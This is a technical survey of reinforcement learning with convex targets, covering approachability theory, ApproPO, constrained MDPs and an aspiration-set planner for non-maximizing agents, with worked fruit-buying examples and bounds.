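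The factor 1/√K matches Blackwell's rate, with episodes in place of rounds. The other factors come from having to learn the environment. For example, doubling the episode length requires 16 times as many episodes to reach the same distance, although returns can then also be twice as large. Without an opponent, the factor B disappears and H⁴ becomes H³. Yu and colleagues show that this second bound is nearly the best possible in S, A, H and K when there are no more criteria than states. A gap of √d remains between their result and the known lower bound.

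Doing as well as the best policy in hindsight is hard in this setting even with a single reward. In *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, Ablin and Cohen (2025) cite a lower bound on regret of order min(√(2^H · T), T) over T episodes of H steps when the transition probabilities are unknown. With 20 steps per episode, regret can therefore grow linearly for about the first million episodes.

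Ablin and Cohen avoid this obstacle in games where swapping the two players' actions in any state reverses the sign of the payoff. If each pair of actions occurs as often as its mirror image in every state, all payoffs cancel, so a player can aim for a draw without knowing the payoffs. They use a reduction based on approachability to construct a strategy whose expected total payoff over T episodes is within O(n·√(T·S·H)) of zero, for n actions. The strategy needs the opponent's actions, but not the payoffs or transition probabilities.

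When there is no opponent, the player can also minimize a convex cost while approaching the target. Yu and colleagues then need the additional condition that the boundary of the target must not be tangent to the boundary of the feasible set. If the two are nearly tangent, a return slightly outside the target can have a much lower cost than any return inside it, and the algorithm may end up outside. The bound on the excess cost therefore grows as the angle between the boundaries shrinks, with a factor of 2 at a right angle and about 19 at 6 degrees.

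### Moving the repetition into training

Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, use approachability in a different way. Their algorithm, ApproPO, faces no opponent, and its guarantee doesn't concern an average over time. It searches for a policy whose expected measurements lie in a convex target set C. A measurement vector z records what happens in each step, such as the distance traveled or a collision. The long-term measurement of a policy π is

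z̄(π) = expected value of z₀ + γz₁ + γ²z₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99, a measurement of 1 in every step adds up to 100.

The algorithm searches for a mixed policy, a lottery from which the agent draws one policy before the episode starts. The long-term measurement of a mixed policy is the weighted average of its component policies' measurements. In the example with the irreversible choice, a lottery with equal chances of an orchard and a pasture yields expected amounts of fruit and milk that meet the target, although no single run approaches it.

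If C is a convex cone, the distance formula from online learning turns the search into a game:

minimize over μ the maximum over λ of λ · z̄(μ).

The vector λ ranges over the steering directions of length at most 1 in the polar cone. By the minimax theorem, the value stays the same if λ comes first and the policy second. Training then consists of repeated rounds:

1. An online learner picks a direction λₜ.
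2. A reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy πₜ that does well on the scalar reward −λₜ · z.
3. Test runs of πₜ give an estimate of its long-term measurement.
4. The learner uses this estimate to update the direction by online gradient descent.

After T rounds, ApproPO returns the lottery that picks each of the T policies with equal probability. The lottery's long-term measurement is the average of the measurements found during training, so a bound on that average also holds in expectation for a single episode. Blackwell's player needs repeated rounds of the actual game, whereas ApproPO does the repetition during training.

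Miryoosefi and colleagues call the algorithm in step 2 a best-response oracle if its policy comes within ε₀ of the highest possible reward. Let ε₁ be the largest error in the estimates of step 3, and let B be the largest possible length of a measurement vector. Their Theorem 3.3 bounds the distance between the long-term measurement of the returned mixed policy μ̄ and the target:

dist(z̄(μ̄), C) ≤ min over μ of dist(z̄(μ), C) + (B/(1−γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

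The minimum on the right is zero if some mixed policy reaches the target. For other bounded convex sets, lifting the target to a cone gives a similar bound with larger constants.

For B = 1 and γ = 0.99, with small errors, the main term is 100/√T. It equals 10 after 100 rounds, 1 after 10,000 and 0.1 after a million. Since long-term measurements can have length up to 100, a distance of 1 may be acceptable, but each of the 10,000 rounds can involve training a policy from scratch. With γ = 0.9, the main term is 10/√T, so the same distance takes a hundredth of the rounds. The last two terms don't shrink with T, so if the oracle's policies can fall short of the best reward by up to 0.5, the bound stays above 0.5 however long training lasts.

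### An oracle that only has to do well enough

To reach a target set, ApproPO needs only a positive-response oracle, which can stop at any policy whose reward for the given direction is at least −ε₀, even if it isn't the best one. If some mixed policy reaches the cone C, its weighted sum λ · z̄ is at most zero for every direction λ in the polar cone, so its expected reward is at least zero. At least one of the policies in the mixture must then also have a reward of at least zero, so there is a policy for the oracle to find. Not requiring the best policy is also relevant to safety for a planner meant to avoid maximization.

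With a positive-response oracle, ApproPO either reports that the target is infeasible or returns a mixed policy that satisfies the same bound without the minimum term. It reports infeasibility if the estimated reward in some round falls below −(ε₀ + ε₁), which cannot happen for a feasible target if the oracle works as assumed. In practice, Miryoosefi and colleagues stop the reinforcement learning algorithm once its average reward over recent episodes is high enough. If this takes too long, they call the target "empirically infeasible", though the algorithm may just have failed to find a suitable policy.

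They also store every policy found so far with its estimated measurements. When the direction changes, they compute each stored policy's reward directly from these estimates. If one is good enough, the round requires no new training. Otherwise, training starts from the best stored policy.

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO in a small grid world, where a Mars rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. In 5 percent of steps, the environment replaces the rover's action with a random one. An episode ends at a rock, at the goal or after 300 steps. The target set required the discounted probability of hitting a rock to be at most 0.2 and the reward, which penalizes long routes, to be at least −0.17.

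A second version of the target also required the rover to vary its route. The vector of visit frequencies had to lie within 0.12 of the uniform distribution over the cells in the upper-right triangle of the grid. This constraint raised the number of steering weights from 2 to 66.

The comparison method, RCPO, maximizes reward and can only handle separate limits on each measurement. Over 25 runs, both versions of ApproPO met the safety limit on average and reached a similar reward to RCPO after about 8,000 steps in the environment. The version with the diversity constraint, which RCPO cannot enforce, also spread its visits more widely.

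This is an early result on a very easy problem. The experiment used a reward limit slightly below what RCPO had achieved, and the results shown for each method are from its best learning rate. The theorem doesn't explain the speed. If B = 1, the main term would still be 1.1 after 8,000 rounds of training, which is too large to guarantee a collision probability near 0.2. The experiment therefore supports the method more than the bound, and leaves open how well ApproPO works in large environments.

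### Exploring once for every direction

ApproPO has no useful bound on the total number of episodes it needs, because each call to its oracle may require new exploration. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) separates exploration from steering. The transition probabilities are the same for every steering direction, so the agent can learn them once and reuse them.

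In the first phase, the agent explores without using any payoffs and tries to learn the environment well enough to plan for any reward. The second phase consists of rounds like those of ApproPO. In each round, the agent computes a policy for the current direction from the stored data, runs it for one episode and updates the direction with the observed return. The result is again a lottery over all the policies.

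To come within ε of the smallest achievable distance, the agent needs on the order of min(d, S)·H⁴·S·A/ε² episodes of exploration when ε is small, ignoring logarithmic factors. The second phase adds about H²/ε² episodes. With 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and 3 criteria, the second number is smaller than the first by a factor of 600,000. Steering toward a convex set therefore takes hardly more episodes than learning the environment well enough to maximize any weighted sum of the criteria.

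The total is worse by a factor of H than the one Yu and colleagues' method gives without an opponent. But the approach works with any algorithm for reward-free exploration, so better exploration algorithms directly improve it. Miryoosefi and Jin use this to obtain the first such guarantee for certain environments with infinitely many states, whose payoffs and transitions are linear in a known list of features. They also show that a method for reaching a target set can minimize a cost within it. The agent includes a cost limit in the definition of the target and finds the lowest feasible limit by binary search, which multiplies the number of episodes by only a logarithmic factor.

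The approach extends to games with an opponent, but the agent must first practice while controlling both players. Another drawback is that exploration ignores the payoffs, so the method limits only the final policy. For example, a rover may hit any number of rocks while exploring. By contrast, the method of Yu and colleagues counts every episode toward the average, including those in which the agent is still learning.

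### Convex constraints in 2025 and 2026

Misra and colleagues extend the approach of Mannor and Shimkin to environments where the state is continuous, such as the temperature and humidity of a room. The chance of returning to exactly the same temperature is typically zero, so no single state can serve as the reference state. They use a region instead and, after a minimum number of steps, wait for the state to return to it. They also assume that the state tends to drift back toward this region under every policy, so the system must still be able to recover from anything the player does.

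One learner adjusts its policy continuously as the steering direction slowly changes. The eventual distance from the target is at most the sum of four errors, which arise because the policy may not yet be the best available for the current direction, the available policies may be too limited, the direction may lag behind the average, and a cycle may end at a different point in the region from where it began. The last error shrinks as the minimum cycle length grows.

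They tested this method in a simulated room with a heat pump, where an adversary influenced the outdoor temperature and decided when people were present. The target set limited the average violation of the comfort range to 0.5 degrees, the scaled humidity violation to 0.03 and the cost to EUR 0.20 an hour. The table shows averages over 12 runs of 180 simulated days.

| Method | Distance from the target | Comfort violation (degrees) | Humidity violation | Cost (EUR per hour) |
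|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner with a changing direction | 0.064 | 0.524 | 0.029 | 0.207 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.116 | 0.612 | 0.020 | 0.195 |
| Fifteen learners, one for each direction | 0.209 | 0.658 | 0.036 | 0.209 |
| Maximizing comfort under constraints | 0.316 | 0.804 | 0.012 | 0.201 |
| Thermostat | 3.208 | 0.003 | 0.190 | 0.115 |

The method with one learner came closest, but it slightly exceeded two of the limits. The fifteen learners did worse than fixed weights because each received only a share of the data. This drawback of the many-directions algorithm does not appear in the theory, which assumes unlimited time.

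Other research studies how to minimize a convex loss that depends on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Expected totals are linear in these frequencies, so their distance to a convex target set is one such loss. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (2026) studies losses of this kind for policies that repeat periodically, and *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) extends them to two-player games. The second paper also distinguishes goals for infinitely many runs from goals for a limited number. For example, a lottery between an orchard and a pasture gives a balanced mixture over infinitely many runs, but never in a single run.

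Much of the theoretical work on constrained MDPs in 2026 concerns this weakness of lotteries. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that a mixed policy requires storing every policy from training. It also satisfies the constraints only in expectation over the draw, so the policy the agent draws may violate them badly. They therefore look for methods whose final policy satisfies the constraints by itself.

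The two-state example from the first section shows why the final policy of a standard method can fail. The agent has to move half the time, but unless the weight λ on the constraint is exactly 1, the best policy either always moves or never does. A method that raises λ after violations and lowers it otherwise will keep switching between these two policies, so the fraction of time the agent moves is one half only when averaged over many rounds.

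Lu and colleagues add a small reward for randomness, with weight τ. In the two-state example, the best probability of moving then becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − λ)/τ)).

This probability falls smoothly as λ rises and equals one half at λ = 1. The weight can settle at that value, and the final policy then satisfies the constraint by randomizing at each decision instead of using a single lottery over policies before the episode.

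If the method solves the scalar problem accurately before each change of λ, the number of policy updates needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε². If it solves only the first problem accurately and then makes one policy update between changes, the number grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 100 times as many updates in the first case and 3,200 times as many in the second. Most earlier guarantees of this kind required every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state, which is rarely true in practice. Lu and colleagues remove this requirement.

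*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, obtains guarantees for the final policy by a different optimization method. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) extends such guarantees to agents that still have to explore. However, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) still relies on lotteries.

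Lu and colleagues solve a narrower problem than ApproPO does, because each of their constraints is a threshold on one expected sum. Several thresholds together can describe any convex set with finitely many flat sides, such as a box, but they can only approximate a set with a curved boundary, like the rover's diversity constraint. Exact requirements can also cause difficulty, because many methods that adjust weights like λ assume, as Yu and colleagues note, that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. An order for exactly ten pieces of fruit means "at least ten" and "at most ten", and no policy can satisfy both with room to spare.

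## How an aspiration-set planner works

The planner of Dima and colleagues computes in advance which expected Totals the agent can reach from each state, then turns the goal for the episode into a goal for each step. Because it doesn't have to find the right weights for the metrics, it can handle exact requirements, such as an expected total of ten pieces of fruit, and even an aspiration set that is a single point.

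The planner requires a complete model of the task, with finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities. The model must also be acyclic, meaning the agent can never return to a state it has left. Any task with a fixed time limit meets this condition if the state includes the time, although this multiplies the number of states. Each step changes the d metrics by a vector f(s, a, s′), which depends on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. The aspiration set is a convex polytope, a bounded convex region with flat sides.

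### What the agent can still achieve

For each state s, the feasible set V(s) contains every expected future Total that some policy can produce from s. The set Q(s, a) contains those that remain possible once the agent has decided on action a. At a final state nothing more can happen, so V(s) contains only the zero vector. Two rules then determine all the other sets, working backward:

Q(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · (f(s, a, s′) + V(s′))

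V(s) = all mixtures Σ over a of p(a) · Q(s, a), for all probability distributions p over the actions

A weighted sum of sets contains every weighted sum of points that uses one point from each set.

Suppose an agent drives to a fruit market that is equally likely to be small or large. At the small market it can buy up to 10 pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, so the feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). At the large market it can buy up to 30 pieces. The first rule averages the two triangles, so the feasible set for the drive is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (20, 0) and (0, 20).

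The backward calculation needs an end to start from. In *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) study tasks that go on forever, with later costs discounted, and prove that the attainable cost vectors at each state still satisfy a recursion of this kind. They also warn that if someone picks an attainable vector for each starting state separately, there may be no single Markov policy that achieves all of them, because such a policy depends only on the current state and the time. For example, if two starting points lead to the same shop, the policy has to behave the same way there whichever route the agent took. The planner of Dima and colleagues isn't restricted in this way, because it stores its current aspiration, which can depend on the route.

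### Keeping every later aspiration feasible

The agent starts with an aspiration set inside the feasible set of the initial state and updates it twice in each step. In state s, with current aspiration set E, it chooses probabilities p(a) and an aspiration set E_a inside Q(s, a) for each action, such that

Σ over a of p(a) · E_a lies inside E.

After drawing an action, it needs an aspiration set E_s′ inside V(s′) for each possible next state, such that

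Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · (f(s, a, s′) + E_s′) lies inside E_a.

The two rules for feasible sets ensure that suitable sets exist, so the agent never faces a goal it cannot meet, however random events turn out. Dima and colleagues call this property an invariant of the algorithm.

It follows by backward induction that the agent fulfills the original aspiration. The claim is trivial at a final state. At any earlier state, suppose that the expected future Total from every possible next state lies in that state's aspiration set. Then the expected Total after each action lies in E_a by the second condition, so the expected Total from the current state lies in E by the first. The result is exact, with no error term that shrinks over time, but it assumes that the model's probabilities are correct.

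These conditions do not determine how large the later sets should be. Larger sets keep more behavior acceptable in later steps, but smaller sets are easier to combine, which gives the agent more choice in the current step.

### Replacing feasible sets with simplices

Feasible sets can have complicated shapes. For example, averaging two differently shaped triangles can produce a hexagon, and the number of corners can keep growing with every step backward. The planner therefore works with a simpler set inside each feasible set.

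The planner first selects d + 1 reference policies, where d is the number of metrics. Their expected future Totals from a state form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for two metrics and a tetrahedron for three. Each action has a similar simplex, whose corners are the expected Totals of the reference policies after that action. Dima and colleagues show that these simplices can replace the feasible sets throughout the argument, as long as the initial aspiration set overlaps the simplex of the initial state.

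Suitable reference policies exist whenever the aspiration is feasible. Every feasible expected Total is a mixture of the expected Totals of at most d + 1 deterministic policies without memory, where d is the number of metrics. The fruit errand from the first section has three metrics, so four reference policies are enough.

A lottery over the reference policies would fulfill the aspiration. To reach (10, 5) in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (20, 0) and (0, 20), an agent could buy only apples with probability 1/2, only oranges with probability 1/4 and nothing with probability 1/4. However, it would follow an extreme plan every time. The rest of the algorithm lets the agent choose more moderate actions while keeping the same guarantee.

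### One free action and several corrective ones

In each state, the planner goes through five steps:

1. It draws a line from the center of the aspiration set to each corner of the state's simplex. The actions whose own simplices touch this line form the directional action set for that corner. The action of the corresponding reference policy always belongs to it.
2. It picks one free candidate from all available actions and one corrective candidate from each directional set. The designer can use any rule for these choices, including a random one.
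3. It gives each candidate an aspiration set by shifting a copy of the current set until it fits into the candidate's simplex, and shrinking it if necessary. For a corrective candidate, the copy moves toward the corner. For the free candidate, it moves toward the center of that candidate's simplex.
4. It solves a linear program to find probabilities for the d + 2 candidates. The resulting mixture of their aspiration sets must lie inside the current set, and the probability of the free candidate must be as large as possible.
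5. It draws a candidate, executes it and remembers its aspiration set.

The linear program always has a solution. The center of the aspiration set lies inside the simplex, so shifts toward the corners can cancel out. If they do, the mixture of the shifted copies lies inside the original set, because that set is convex.

Suppose the agent is at its last stall and can buy nothing, 20 apples, 20 oranges, or a crate of 8 apples and 6 oranges. The aspiration is the point (10, 5), for 10 apples and 5 oranges. The first three purchases are the reference outcomes, and the crate is the free candidate. The episode ends after the purchase, so each action has a single outcome, and the program is

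maximize p₀ subject to p₀·(8, 6) + p₁·(0, 0) + p₂·(20, 0) + p₃·(0, 20) = (10, 5),

where the probabilities must add up to 1. The condition for oranges is 6p₀ + 20p₃ = 5, so p₀ can be at most 5/6. If the agent buys 20 apples with the remaining probability of 1/6, the expected number of apples is 8 · 5/6 + 20 · 1/6 = 10, as required. The agent therefore buys the crate five times out of six and 20 apples otherwise.

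The closer the free candidate comes to the aspiration, the more likely it is, though the direction of its error also matters. The table shows the solution for different crates.

| Free candidate (apples, oranges) | Its probability | 20 apples | 20 oranges | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (8, 6) | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 0 |
| (0, 20) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

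A larger aspiration set also helps. If the user accepts an expected 9 to 11 apples and 4 to 6 oranges, the probability of buying the crate with 8 apples and 6 oranges rises from 5/6 to 11/12. If the user accepts 8 to 12 apples and 3 to 7 oranges, the agent can buy that crate with certainty.

### From the action to the next state

When chance influences the outcome of an action, the planner has to turn the action's aspiration into one for the state the agent reaches. Suppose the agent has decided to drive to the market of uncertain size, with the aspiration (10, 5). This point is a mixture of the action's three corners, with weight 1/4 on buying nothing, 1/2 on buying only apples and 1/4 on buying only oranges. The planner applies the same weights to the corners at the market the agent finds. The aspiration becomes (5, 2.5) at the small market and (15, 7.5) at the large one, so the average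 is still (10, 5).

An agent that updates its aspiration by simply subtracting what it has already received can miss its target. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a 2023 post about an internship that Jobst Heitzig supervised, gives an example. An agent wants an expected return of 10, and its first step yields 15 or 1 with equal probability. After receiving 15, it would need a further −5, which is impossible, so it ends with 15. After receiving 1, it aims for 9 more and ends with 10. Its expected return is therefore 12.5. To average 10, it would have to aim for only 4 more after receiving 1.

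The planner's method prevents such errors, but it doesn't compensate for luck the way Blackwell's strategy does. Suppose a neighbor gives the agent 4 apples with probability 1/2, and the gift doesn't affect what the agent can buy later. The planner lowers the aspiration for the remaining steps by 2 apples whether or not the gift arrives. The expected Total is therefore correct beforehand, but 2 apples too high after a gift and 2 too low without one.

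Whole sets need more care than single points. Suppose the aspiration set asks for equal expected numbers of apples and oranges, between one and five of each, and the agent is equally likely to meet an apple seller or an orange seller. If the planner applied the map to every point of the set, the aspiration would become 2 to 10 apples with the apple seller and 2 to 10 oranges with the orange seller. The agent could then buy 10 apples if it met the apple seller and 2 oranges if it met the orange seller, for an expected Total of (5, 1), which is outside the set.

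The planner therefore maps only the center of the set and places a copy of the original set around the new center. If the copy doesn't fit into the next state's simplex, the planner shrinks it. In the market example, an aspiration of 8 to 12 apples and 3 to 7 oranges fits at the large market. At the small market, the planner shrinks the set to 62.5 percent of its width, which gives 3.75 to 6.25 apples and 1.25 to 3.75 oranges.

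Dima and colleagues also describe a variant that cuts off the part of the copy that doesn't fit. This leaves larger sets, but each cut can add up to d + 1 flat sides, so the shapes become more complicated over time.

### Finding the reference policies

The planner first looks for a feasible point x in the aspiration set, then for reference policies whose expected Totals surround it. It starts with an arbitrary direction and works backward through the model to build a policy that picks, in each state, the action whose expected Total lies as nearly as possible in that direction from x. It then checks whether x lies in the convex hull of the points found so far. If it does, a linear program selects d + 1 of them as corners. If not, the planner searches again in the average direction from the known points to x, where a point is likely to be missing.

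This search is a heuristic, because the best angle in each state doesn't necessarily lead to the best angle for the whole episode. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove a bound on the number of rounds, but they conjecture that it grows in proportion to d, the number of metrics, in sufficiently well-behaved random environments. If the points lay in random directions around x, the search would take 2d + 1 rounds on average, or 5 rounds for two metrics and 17 for eight.

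The conjecture was tested in simulations of random, tree-shaped environments. Each episode had 10 steps, with two actions per state and two possible results per action, so there were about a million final states. At each step, every metric increased by a random amount between 0 and 1. In 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from one to eight, the search took fewer than 2d + 1 rounds on average.

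The aspiration in these tests was a total of 5 for each metric, the average an agent would get by acting at random. Such a point tends to lie near the middle of the feasible set, with policies on all sides. When the point is near the edge, most policies lie on one side of it, so the search may take longer. The experiments therefore support the conjecture for moderate goals but provide little evidence about ambitious ones.

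Dima and colleagues compare their conjecture with ApproPO, which appears to need up to the order of 1/ε² learning passes to bring the error below ε. With ε = 0.01, this is on the order of 10,000 passes, compared with about 5 for a search with two metrics. But the ApproPO figure comes from a proven bound for any environment its oracle can handle, while the figure of 5 is a conjectured average. The planner also avoids errors only because it knows the model. If it had to learn the reference values from experience, each pass would introduce errors.

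ApproPO is also the paper's only link to approachability theory. Dima and colleagues cite it as a similar approach to convex goals, but they don't cite Blackwell's theorem. Their proof relies on backward induction and the geometry of convex sets, so the theorem isn't needed.

### The cost of planning

Each round of the search passes once through all combinations of state, action and next state. The preparation time is therefore proportional to the number of combinations times the number of rounds. There is no proven bound on the number of rounds.

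Dima and colleagues prove bounds on the computation time for each step of an episode. If the aspiration set is a simplex, choosing an action takes time of order d⁴·|A|·L, where d is the number of metrics, |A| is the number of actions and L is the numerical precision. Updating the aspiration after the action takes time of order d³·L. Doubling the number of actions therefore doubles the first bound, and doubling the number of metrics multiplies it by 16. The number of states doesn't affect the time each step takes during an episode.

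For other shapes, the amount of computation also depends on the number of corners. A box is the natural choice for a user who sets a separate limit for each metric, but a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. With ten metrics, a box has 1,024 corners and a simplex has 11, so the part of the bound that grows with the number of actions is about 900 times larger for the box. The planner's computation is therefore polynomial in the number of metrics only if the aspiration set has few corners. A user with many metrics could place a simplex inside the box, but this would make the goal stricter.

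The units of measurement don't affect the guarantee. If a user measures cost in cents instead of euros, the shifting and shrinking work the same way. However, the change distorts the angles in the search for reference policies, so the planner may get a different simplex.

### A single metric

With one metric, such as the number of apples, the aspiration is an interval, and so is each simplex, which runs between the expected Totals of a minimizing and a maximizing policy. If the free candidate leads to too many apples, the planner mixes it with a corrective candidate that leads to fewer, and vice versa.

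The free candidate can have a probability of zero. Suppose the aspiration is exactly 10 apples. The free candidate is a trip to a wholesaler, where the agent has to buy at least 15. The downward candidate is a trip to a grocer who sells between 5 and 12. The planner sets the aspiration for the grocer to 10, because this is within the grocer's range. Any chance of visiting the wholesaler would then raise the expected number above 10, so the agent always goes to the grocer. The agent could have visited the wholesaler with probability 1/3 if it had planned to buy only 7.5 apples from the grocer, but the planner fixes the candidates' aspirations before it calculates their probabilities.

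Shrinking the sets early helps avoid this. If the aspiration is 8 to 12 apples and the planner doesn't shrink it, the wholesaler's interval is 15 to 19 and the grocer's is 8 to 12, so the free candidate again has probability zero. If the planner halves the width, the intervals are 15 to 17 and 9 to 11, and the agent can visit the wholesaler with probability 1/6 without exceeding an expected 12 apples.

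Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that reduces the volume of the aspiration set by the same amount in each step. With T steps left, it multiplies the width by at most (1 − 1/T)^(1/d), so the set becomes a single point in the last step. In their sample run on a 25-cell grid with two metrics, the set shrank smoothly over ten steps, and the final point lay inside the original set.

A user can also ask for at least a certain number of apples by letting the interval extend up to the maximum. This resembles Simon's satisficing, but the agent's later aspirations may exclude the maximum. Suppose the aspiration is 10 to 20 apples, where 20 is the most the agent can expect on average, and a coin toss decides whether it finds an orchard with 40 apples or none. The center, 15, is three quarters of the way from 0 to 20. If the agent finds the orchard, the center moves to 30, three quarters of the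 way from 0 to 40, and the aspiration becomes 25 to 35 apples, which excludes picking all 40.

If the planner instead rescaled the whole interval, the aspiration at the orchard would be 20 to 40. Dima and colleagues note that this version behaves like a quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random among the top few percent of options. They add that rescaling whole sets doesn't work with several metrics, as the example with the two fruit sellers shows.

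### Probabilities as metrics

An aspiration set can also limit the probabilities of several events at once, using the same kind of metric as in the example of the mixed basket. Each event gets a metric that equals 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. For k desirable events that should each have a probability of at least α, and d − k undesirable ones that should each have a probability of at most β, the set is

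[α, 1]^k × [0, β]^(d−k).

For example, a user might want a delivery robot to have at least a 95 percent chance of delivering a parcel and at most a 1 percent chance of breaking it. The aspiration set is then the rectangle [0.95, 1] × [0, 0.01]. The two events needn't be independent or mutually exclusive, but the goal must be feasible.

Each limit applies to only one event. If a robot has to deliver two parcels, each with a probability of at least 95 percent, it may fail to deliver at least one of them in up to 10 percent of cases. A user who cares whether both parcels arrive needs a third metric for that event.

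This form of aspiration fits the planner's guarantee best because the user wants to limit the expected value itself. But the state has to record everything the events depend on, and a list of separate limits is a box, so planning with many events takes a lot of computation.

### Using the free choice for safety

Dima and colleagues propose several criteria for picking the free and corrective candidates. One of them, a safety criterion called disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried or malfunctioned. Formally, it is the largest entropy of the future course of events that any policy could cause. The planner can calculate it backward from the final states, where it is zero, using the rule

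H(s) = log Σ over a of exp(H(s, a)).

Here H(s, a) is the expected potential of the next state plus the entropy of the transition. If no action has a random result, exp(H(s)) is the number of action sequences the agent could still carry out. A room that leaves three possible sequences has a potential of log 3, while a control room that leaves a thousand has a potential of log 1,000. An agent that prefers low values will tend to stay out of the control room.

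Other criteria favor a low variance of the Total, or actions similar to a default policy the designer has learned from observing people. Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing any of these criteria, since this could bring back the side effects of maximization. They instead combine the criteria into a weighted sum and choose actions at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the sum rises. They also regard randomness as a modest safety measure in itself, because a random adequate action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

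Criteria that consider only the next step can have unwanted effects. Suppose a robot has to move 12 boxes in six hours and can carry at most four an hour. If it always chooses the smallest load that keeps the goal feasible, it will do nothing for three hours and then work at full capacity until the end. Farsighted criteria avoid this, but using them requires calculating how the planner will act in later steps. Dima and colleagues therefore describe a version that calculates the probabilities of all actions in a state instead of sampling the candidates first. Ten actions and three metrics can produce up to 100,000 combinations of candidates, but this version needs only one linear program per state because it averages the aspiration sets for each direction.

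The paper leaves open the empirical question of whether these criteria make an agent safer. Its experiments concern only the number of search rounds, and its proofs cover only the expected Total. If the criteria fail to detect a danger, the guarantee does not protect against it.

### From planning to learning, and what followed

For environments too large for exact planning, Dima and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to estimate the values of the reference policies. They mention that preliminary results for a single metric suggest this is viable.

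In the earlier experiments in *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, the agent learned estimates of the highest and lowest achievable returns and used them to rescale its aspiration. This showed promise in bandit problems, where actions affect only the reward, but fell short in more complex environments. Rescaling depends on the actual values of the estimates, whereas an agent that maximizes only needs to know which action is best, so it can tolerate estimates that are all too low by the same amount. In a boat race and a repeated bandit problem, the estimates were still too low after 100,000 steps, even though the policies had settled. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as simple subtraction. In an empty grid world, the method still performed poorly.

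This work belongs to SatisfIA, a project on non-maximizing agents that Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. As an example of an aspiration, the project's website suggests asking an AI system to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's economic output. The project's series of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, develops the algorithm in detail for one metric and only outlines it for several. The outlined version has corrective candidates but no free one, and it rescales whole sets from one state to the next. The 2024 paper adds the free candidate and replaces the rescaling with shifted copies. The institute published the planner's Python code as *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024).

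Heitzig has since also worked on a different approach with Potham. Their paper *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that an agent should preserve people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, without knowing which goals they have. It combines this ability across goals, people and time into a single measure of human power, with extra weight on people who have little power. The world model is again finite and acyclic, but the agent now softly maximizes this measure by choosing actions at random while favoring those that lead to higher values.

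## What averages, expectations and totals each guarantee

The aspiration planner brings the expected Total into a convex set without using Blackwell's theorem. We can see why by treating a whole episode as one round of a Blackwell game in which the player's action is a policy, the payoff is the expected Total, and the opponent's only action is to do nothing.

### When nobody plays against the agent

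Write E for the aspiration set and V for the feasible set of the initial state. Both are closed, bounded and convex. As before, σ(u) is the largest weighted sum ⟨u, z⟩ over the target, which is now E. With no opponent to guard against, the player can enforce a halfspace as soon as one feasible point lies in it, so Blackwell's condition becomes

min over z in V of ⟨u, z⟩ ≤ σ(u), for every direction u.

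The minimum of ⟨u, v⟩ over v in V is at most σ(u) for every direction u exactly when E and V have a point in common. If z* lies in both sets, then ⟨u, z*⟩ ≤ σ(u) because z* belongs to E, and the minimum over V can be no larger than ⟨u, z*⟩. If the sets have no common point, a hyperplane strictly separates them. When u is perpendicular to this hyperplane and points from E toward V, ⟨u, v⟩ exceeds σ(u) for every v in V, so the condition fails.

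At the fruit market of uncertain size, the feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (20, 0) and (0, 20). An order for 12 to 20 apples and 12 to 20 oranges fails in the direction (−1, −1). The weighted sum is at most −24 in the aspiration set and at least −20 in the triangle, because the agent can expect no more than 20 pieces in total. The closest feasible point to the order is (10, 10), which is 2.83 away from (12, 12). The user would have to enlarge the order by this distance, the margin δ, to reach the triangle. An order for 8 to 20 of each contains (10, 10), so it fails in no direction.

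The second half of the argument is the separation step that Abernethy and colleagues use for games. In a game, the other half needs the minimax theorem, because the player must commit before the opponent does. Here there is no opponent, so "satisfiable", "response-satisfiable" and "approachable" all reduce to the same condition, that two convex sets overlap. An agent that knows the model can pick a policy whose expected Total lies in the overlap and use it in every episode. By the law of large numbers, the average of the actual Totals then converges to that expected Total. Blackwell's strategy can still help to find such a policy, which is how ApproPO uses it during training, but it doesn't make more goals achievable.

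So the theorem neither supports nor threatens the planner's guarantee.

### With an opponent or an unknown model

Yu and colleagues classify problems by whether the agent has an opponent and whether a round lasts one step or several. The planner's problem belongs with constrained MDPs, which have several steps and no opponent. Adding an opponent changes what the agent can guarantee in a single episode.

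A household needs 10 apples a week. The agent buys some, and then a neighbor brings between 0 and 4 more. If the agent knew in advance that the neighbor would bring y apples, it would buy 10 − y. Without knowing y, it can buy 8 and end up with 8 to 12. No other purchase guarantees a total closer to 10, because the possible totals always span 4 apples, so one end of the range is at least 2 away from 10. As in the diagonal game, the target is response-satisfiable but not satisfiable.

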